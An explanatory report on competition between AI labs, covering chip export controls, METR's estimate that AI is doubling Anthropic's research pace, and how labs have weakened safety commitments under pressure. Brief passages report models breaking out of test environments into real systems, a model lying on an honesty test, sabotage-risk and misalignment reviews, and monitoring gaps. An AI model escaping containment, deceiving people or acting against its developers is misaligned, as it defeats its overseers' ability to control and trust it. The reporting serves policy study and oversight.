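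Chinese labs can't buy all the chips they can afford, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Chinese factories don't yet make enough good substitutes. For a time Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower connections between chips, which made it harder to use thousands of them on one training run. Chinese developers can also rent chips through cloud companies or buy smuggled ones, so the controls raise the cost of compute without cutting off the supply.

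It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese lag comes from export controls, because Chinese labs also have much less money. MiniMax and Z.ai could not have matched Anthropic's orders even without the controls. In April Epoch AI thought the gap in compute was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, and might widen as American labs opened much larger data centres. It was less sure about later years, since China could expand its own chip production and a change in American policy could suddenly alter the supply.

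## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead permanent

A lab that can't buy more chips can still pull ahead if its models find better ways to use the ones it has. A model can write training code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. The lab with the best model might therefore build the next one sooner than its rivals, and it might keep its best models for its own researchers. If AI systems designed their successors without human help, and did it faster each time, researchers would call the result an intelligence explosion.

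AI already does part of the work of AI research. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. No rival could simply buy Mythos Preview at the time. Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, although Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

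### What faster research does to a lead

Suppose two labs each gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), roughly the trend at the frontier since late 2024, and the leader is three months ahead. The gap between their models is then 3.5 points. If both labs double their pace on the same day, the gap stays at 3.5 points, but the lead shrinks from three months to six weeks because the follower now covers those points twice as fast.

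The labs probably won't speed up at the same time. If the extra speed comes from having a good enough model, the follower speeds up when its own model reaches that level, three months after the leader. By then the gap has grown to 7 points, which is three months of progress at the new pace.

| When the follower doubles its pace | Gap in ECI points | Time the follower needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
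| Same day as the leader | 3.5 | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 months later | 5.25 | 2.25 months |
| 3 months later | 7 | 3 months |
| Not within a year | 17.5 after a year, and growing | 15 months |

So the lead in months grows only if the follower has to wait longer than three months for the same help. But the gap in ability can grow quickly even if the lead in months stays the same. If the leader's pace doubled every three months, and the follower's did the same three months behind, the gap would grow from 3.5 points to 28 in nine months, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A leader that needed a large advantage only once, for example to take a market before anyone could respond, might not need its lead to last.

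### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, so release delays did not distort the timeline, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

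Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain and covers well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

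| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the other choices fitted the data about equally well. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could arise because the main analysis may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

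The case for a lasting acceleration depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The newer unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important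 parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted estimates of its algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If he is right, part of Anthropic's advantage comes from methods that rivals could copy if they knew about them.

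Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Its private estimate of the speedup was just below two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

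### How compute limits the speed-up

To double a lab's progress, AI has to make its researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the lab's methods use it. Suppose compute and methods each normally contribute one unit of progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four.

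Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as people. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two are equally important:

new ideas = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, tripling the output of ideas takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that, at the outset, AI needed to make researchers four to nine times faster. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and staff who feel faster may not produce the next model any sooner.

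Under the formula, a shortage of compute may prevent an explosion, because ten times the labour gives only about three times as many ideas if the chips for experiments stay the same. But the shortage need not help a poorer lab catch up. A follower with as many equally good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute finds ideas about a third as fast. If equally capable AI systems did all the research at both labs, the labour would run on chips too, so the follower would also have a tenth of the labour and find ideas a tenth as fast. Automating research could therefore make a lead in compute a bigger advantage than it is today.

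### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published Pachocki's chart of the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra is now at about 0.76. The fall since GPT-4 means that the geometric average probability OpenAI's best released model gives to the correct next piece of text has risen from roughly 40% to 47%.

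Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham date the break in the trend to February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, each further tenfold increase in compute should reduce the loss by less, so something besides compute probably changed.

AI may have helped, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining in those years. Human researchers could have produced the improvements gradually, and OpenAI could then have put them all into its models within a few months. gw doesn't insist that this happened but treats it as the default explanation. The average since GPT-4 gives it some support, since a fall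 of 0.15 in three years and eight months is about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the pace since February.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, but he doubts that an artefact explains the break. OpenAI admits, however, that its set of held-out text is small.

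Even an accurate loss figure leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The reverse may have happened this year, when the loss broke its trend and the ECI did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at reasoning through a problem over thousands of tokens.

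### One lab or several

The public scores look more like labs speeding up at different times than like Anthropic alone speeding up, which would put its rivals in the last row of the table of leads. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, separates the ECI record by lab. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its old pace.

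nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's speed-up is just large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving about a year later than at OpenAI. METR partly agrees, since it too thinks that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. They differ over why the faster pace has continued, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the things Anthropic redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is an ordinary case of a method spreading from one lab to another. If METR is right, OpenAI should soon get similar help from its own models, which are about as capable as Anthropic's.

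Kaplan's chart shows Anthropic's pretraining loss falling too. Mowshowitz has called on Google and others to publish theirs. The evidence so far suggests that two labs have sped up, at different times and on different measures.

### Whether a follower can use the leader's model

A leader that sells access to its best model lets rivals use that model for their own AI research. Suppose a lab builds three generations of models, using each to help build the next, and puts the third on sale. A follower can use the third to help build a fourth without paying to develop the earlier ones. The follower has the model write code and analyse experiments, rather than training on its answers as in distillation. Any software company might make similar requests, so the leader would struggle to tell a rival's from an ordinary customer's.

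How much a follower gains from buying access to the leader's model depends on how far behind it is. Anthropic held back its first Mythos models for about four months. With a delay that long, a rival three months behind would have an equally good model of its own before it could buy access to the leader's, so buying would add little. A rival six months behind would get access two months before it could build an equivalent, but it would have to pay the leader's price and would still need its own chips to run the experiments the model proposed.

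Leading labs may stop selling their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a frontier company, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to reserve for internal use any models that could do AI research, four expected public release, and six thought it would vary or gave another qualified answer. On a looser count, 17 of the 25 expected labs to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves or governments.

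The most common reason for keeping a model private was to avoid helping competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited compute came up in ten. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a lab could gain more by using its chips for research than by selling access to them. Security, or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities, came up in six. A lab could also distil its best model into cheaper ones and sell only those.

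However, people in ten interviews mentioned the need for money. A start-up founder argued that labs must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, so holding a model back is expensive. In seven interviews, people raised the possibility that a government would intervene.

Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues also looked for people who had written or thought about AI that improves itself, and they may take the idea more seriously than most researchers do. Anthropic has since held Mythos back and then released it, which fits both the reasons for withholding a model and the reasons for releasing one. A company with a computing bill as large as Anthropic's would find it hard to keep its best models off the market for years.

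Ideas can also leak without any sale, and a thief who stole a model's parameters could end a lead immediately. But a follower who has only the idea still has to train a new model, which might take three months. In that time, a leader gaining 14 points a year would gain 3.5 points, and one working twice as fast would gain 7. The same leaked idea therefore closes less of the gap when research is faster.

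### When a gap feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models the forces that widen or narrow a lead between two competing economies, rather than two labs. It tracks the gap between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, hardware and sometimes capital. Better AI leads to wider use, which teaches developers how to improve the AI and brings in profits that pay for more hardware. But technology also spreads to the follower, and the leader can't always turn its profits into new capacity quickly.

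The outcome depends on whether the feedback passes a critical threshold. Two of the gaps are enough for a simplified example. Suppose that diffusion removes 40% of the technology gap and 50% of the gap in use each year. Each point of the gap in use adds p points to the technology gap over the year, and each point of the technology gap adds q points to the gap in use. Both gaps grow without limit if

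p × q > 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, their product is 0.15 and the follower eventually catches up. Raising p to 0.5 raises the product to 0.25, and even a small lead then keeps growing. Neither gap directly widens itself in this example, so a lead can keep growing without AI that improves AI. If better AI also speeds up AI research directly, that offsets some of the 40% that diffusion removes and lowers the product needed for a lead to keep growing.

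Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of parameter combinations, covering fast and slow investment, and hardware that does or doesn't limit use. Two patterns recurred. In one, diffusion or slow investment eroded the lead and the economies converged. In the other, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for lasting dominance but not necessary, since learning from use or reinvesting profits can also produce it. Followers did much better when they acted while the gap was small. They could delay or prevent dominance based on investment, but could seldom stop an intelligence explosion once it was established.

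The idea of a threshold also applies to labs, but the forces that widen or narrow a lead differ in strength. Researchers change employers more easily than they change countries, and a customer can switch models much faster than an economy can rebuild its industry. In the example, if leaks removed 60% of the technology gap each year instead of 40%, the threshold would rise to 0.3, and the lead that had been growing would shrink. A follower can also raise money from investors around the world, as long as they still believe in it. But unlike a country, a lab that falls too far behind can go out of business.

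Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. METR found that AI at Anthropic is well short of replacing people completely, so the research still depends partly on people, whom rivals can hire away.

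## What labs have done with their safety work under competitive pressure

Since GPT-4, a leading model has typically stayed ahead of other labs' models for about twelve weeks, so a lab that spends three months testing a finished model may lose its whole lead. In the race models, labs in this position cut their precautions. Labs have cut some since 2023, but often had other reasons, such as better automated tests, cost savings or less government pressure. The best evidence that competition caused a cut is a lab saying so, although labs can also use rivals as an excuse.

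### Shorter tests

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper's eight sources described the tests as less thorough and backed by fewer resources. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

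The timing fits the race models, since OpenAI had almost a year's lead with GPT-4 and usually much shorter ones afterwards.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. Four days after the newspaper's report, it published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It wrote that reasoning methods let it improve models more often and with less training, so its tests had to keep up. Each new frontier model now goes through automated tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. If a model is only slightly better than the last one, six more months of testing might teach OpenAI very little.

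Automation probably explains part of the cut, but it doesn't explain why testers found the work less thorough. Competition may also explain the faster releases, since a lab with no rivals could release several improvements together and test them once.

Anthropic (2026) described a related problem in February. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. At the pace of recent years, three or four new models would take first place on the ECI during a six-month study.

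Testing less often can make the tests better. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic also admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Under its 2025 framework, if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the release happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

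The reasoning is that a strict filter prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and those on an equally capable rival model block 60%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would barely change, it could let its filters weaken until they blocked just over 60%. The least careful lab with an equally capable model would therefore set OpenAI's minimum. But two labs with the same clause could not keep weakening their filters in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other.

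OpenAI judges whether a model is dangerous by comparing the help it could give a novice weapon-maker with the help available from the tools of 2021, before today's chatbots existed. A rival's release therefore doesn't change which models OpenAI counts as dangerous.

OpenAI mentions competitors here and again in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but it describes something they might do. The clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals. It isn't evidence that OpenAI had already removed a safeguard because of them.

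In the same update, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The framework now covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI gave a different reason for this change, arguing that persuasion didn't fit this definition and that it could deal with political manipulation through its rules for users.

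### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons at the time. It often could not tell whether a model had passed one of its danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. For example, RAND's highest level of security, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

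Anthropic blames competition more directly in the policy's current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This is the clearest case of a lab naming competition as a reason for weakening a safety promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

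But the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy always had an escape clause. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The table compares the labs' rules about rivals.

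| Policy | Situation | What the lab may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, second version | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act |
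| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Must delay until it matches them |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A close rival has weak safeguards | May delay, but makes no promise to |

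Anthropic has promised to delay while it is ahead. The leader in the race model behaves in much the same way, taking as much care as its lead allows. But a clear lead is rare. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI in November, so the promise would probably not have applied then.

It also applies only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in a way likely to cause further acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may be close to the second condition.

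The old policy may also have made it harder to judge risks honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have had to stop development. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, describing enormous pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. Even a monopolist would feel some of this pressure, because a pause costs money, but a lab with close rivals could also lose its position.

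Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They note that the company kept all its existing safeguards, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause. The new policy also requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

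### Late reports and disputed compliance

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. None of the twelve was Chinese. The companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have kept their rules, and critics disputed several of those decisions in early 2026.

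In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls High. Gallagher, who writes about the work of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that its rule was ambiguous and was meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test.

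OpenAI's requirements for this level include safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The requirements don't make these safeguards conditional on a model's ability to work alone, but the accompanying description of the risk mentions that ability. OpenAI's reading therefore has some basis, but it makes a safeguard depend on an ability the company can't yet measure well.

On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Under its framework, Google must run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety information. Gallagher suspects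 that Deep Think had been using that model since the update, in which case the public had access to a new frontier model for seven days before Google announced it.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version came out that August, six months after the deadline xAI had accepted at an international summit. It barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a bigger risk when it acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

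In Gallagher's account, none of these three companies blamed a rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released major models in February 2026, so hurry may explain the first two disputes, though the same labs release models in most months. Hurry explains xAI's missed deadline less well, because writing a policy takes almost no compute and needn't delay a model. xAI may have given the policy a low priority.

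Gallagher criticises how Anthropic complied with a California law that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, so its more detailed voluntary policy is not legally binding. Anthropic says it keeps the two apart because the law and its policy cover different things. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned in about 13 minutes last quarter, so it would hardly deter a lab that could gain a week by breaking the rules.

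### What departing staff said

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety. He said safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI seemingly dismissed this criticism, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Neither company commented immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. Because leaving cost him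 money, it is less likely that he was exaggerating the danger to promote Anthropic's technology.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon blames the labs' priorities, but Hubinger's answer suggests the problem might remain unsolved even at a lab that cared about it. Competition would still make this worse by leaving less time to solve it.

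David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, about one every three and a half months. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

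Robinson's main complaint was about OpenAI's culture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that the company finds problems by trial and error after release, which "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures are growing as models become more capable. A company without rivals could work this way too, but it would have less reason to start the next launch before learning from the last.

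People who resign over safety are not a random sample of staff, and satisfied employees seldom write essays saying so. But these three men worked at different companies or in different years, and all said that speed or products came before safety.

### When labs held back

Labs have also given up time and sales for safety. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up much of its lead when it limited its first Mythos models, including Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, to selected partners. The restriction also meant that Anthropic, which was short of chips that spring, did not have to run the model for all its customers.

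OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns this autumn, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations after these failures while they added monitoring, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos before releasing it to the public.

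Anthropic also added stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 without being sure that its models needed them. It says its policy pushed staff to develop better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic describes the burden of those safeguards as reasonable. The promises it dropped in 2026 would have been far more demanding, so its record suggests that a lab under competitive pressure can still take precautions that burden it little, but is much less able to pause for long.

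A lab that refuses a customer's demands can lose that customer but attract others. Early in 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, and that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Ordinary customers rewarded a public stand on principle, but careful testing is much harder for them to see.

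### What outside reviewers found

Outsiders now see much more of the labs' safety work than they did in 2023. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) gives Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might act against people, and was published with an independent review by METR. Early in 2026, while releasing competing models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

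The reviews can be critical. In the spring, METR examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A race could make such mistakes more likely by leaving staff less time to check their work, but this one could also have happened without a race.

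METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models' limits are what keep the risk low, each increase in capability removes some of that protection, and the safeguards have to improve at least as fast.

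Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Even the public version included some lapses. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Competition can make such weaknesses harder to see, because Anthropic's policy lets it remove details of its training methods and other trade secrets before publication, and a lab with close rivals has more of those to protect. METR's findings don't show that competition caused the weaknesses.

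## What experiments and other industries show about racing and carelessness

The record of real labs can't show how they would have behaved without rivals, so some researchers have staged small races as experiments. Economists have also studied competition in fields with far more data than AI.

### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two researchers paid people online to act as the heads of rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

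In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe moves a player one and a half. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 unit of money each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ends, the player who has moved furthest wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize.

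Unsafe choices also create a risk, but only for a player who wins or ties. That player may lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the game lasts five rounds. If Ann and Ben always choose Safe, they tie, and each gets 5 units from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 55. If Ann chooses Unsafe only in the first round, she wins by half a step. She gets 2.4 units from that round, 4 from the other rounds and 100 from the prize, for a total of 106.4. Her risk of losing them is 60% × 1/5 = 12%, so she can expect about 94. Ben gets 4.6.

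Ben can catch up by choosing Unsafe in the second round. They then tie with 56 units each and a 12% risk, so each can expect about 49, less than if neither had taken a risk. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only 24.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted they would choose it less often at 90%. People facing a maximum risk of 10% chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. In that group, 69% were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group facing a 60% maximum, although nationality did not significantly predict choices.

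Players who were more willing to take risks weren't more likely to choose Unsafe either. To measure that willingness, each player was asked before the race to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The opponent's last move mattered much more. For example, a player who had just chosen Safe might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had also chosen Safe. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead, that chance would rise to about 65%.

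The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

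Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more carefully people would have played alone. The loser also escaped the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the lab in second place too. In the experiment, if the maximum risk is 90% and Ann always chooses Unsafe, Ben can expect 6 units from matching her but gets 8.6 by choosing Safe once and letting her win.

### Language models in the same game

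Both researchers also helped test language models on this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players. The table covers six of the models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
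| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but it did not respond to its opponent as they did. Claude Opus 5 came close to what game theory predicts, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. In a model where players tend to switch to whichever strategy earns more, Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people barely reacted to that change. The race models discussed earlier assume that labs weigh risks precisely, and people's weak reaction is some reason to doubt that lab leaders do.

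Instructions affected the models much more than the race did. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing a very risk-averse executive, and others that they were playing a very risk-seeking one. The second description raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, they might therefore be as cautious or as incautious as it told them to be.

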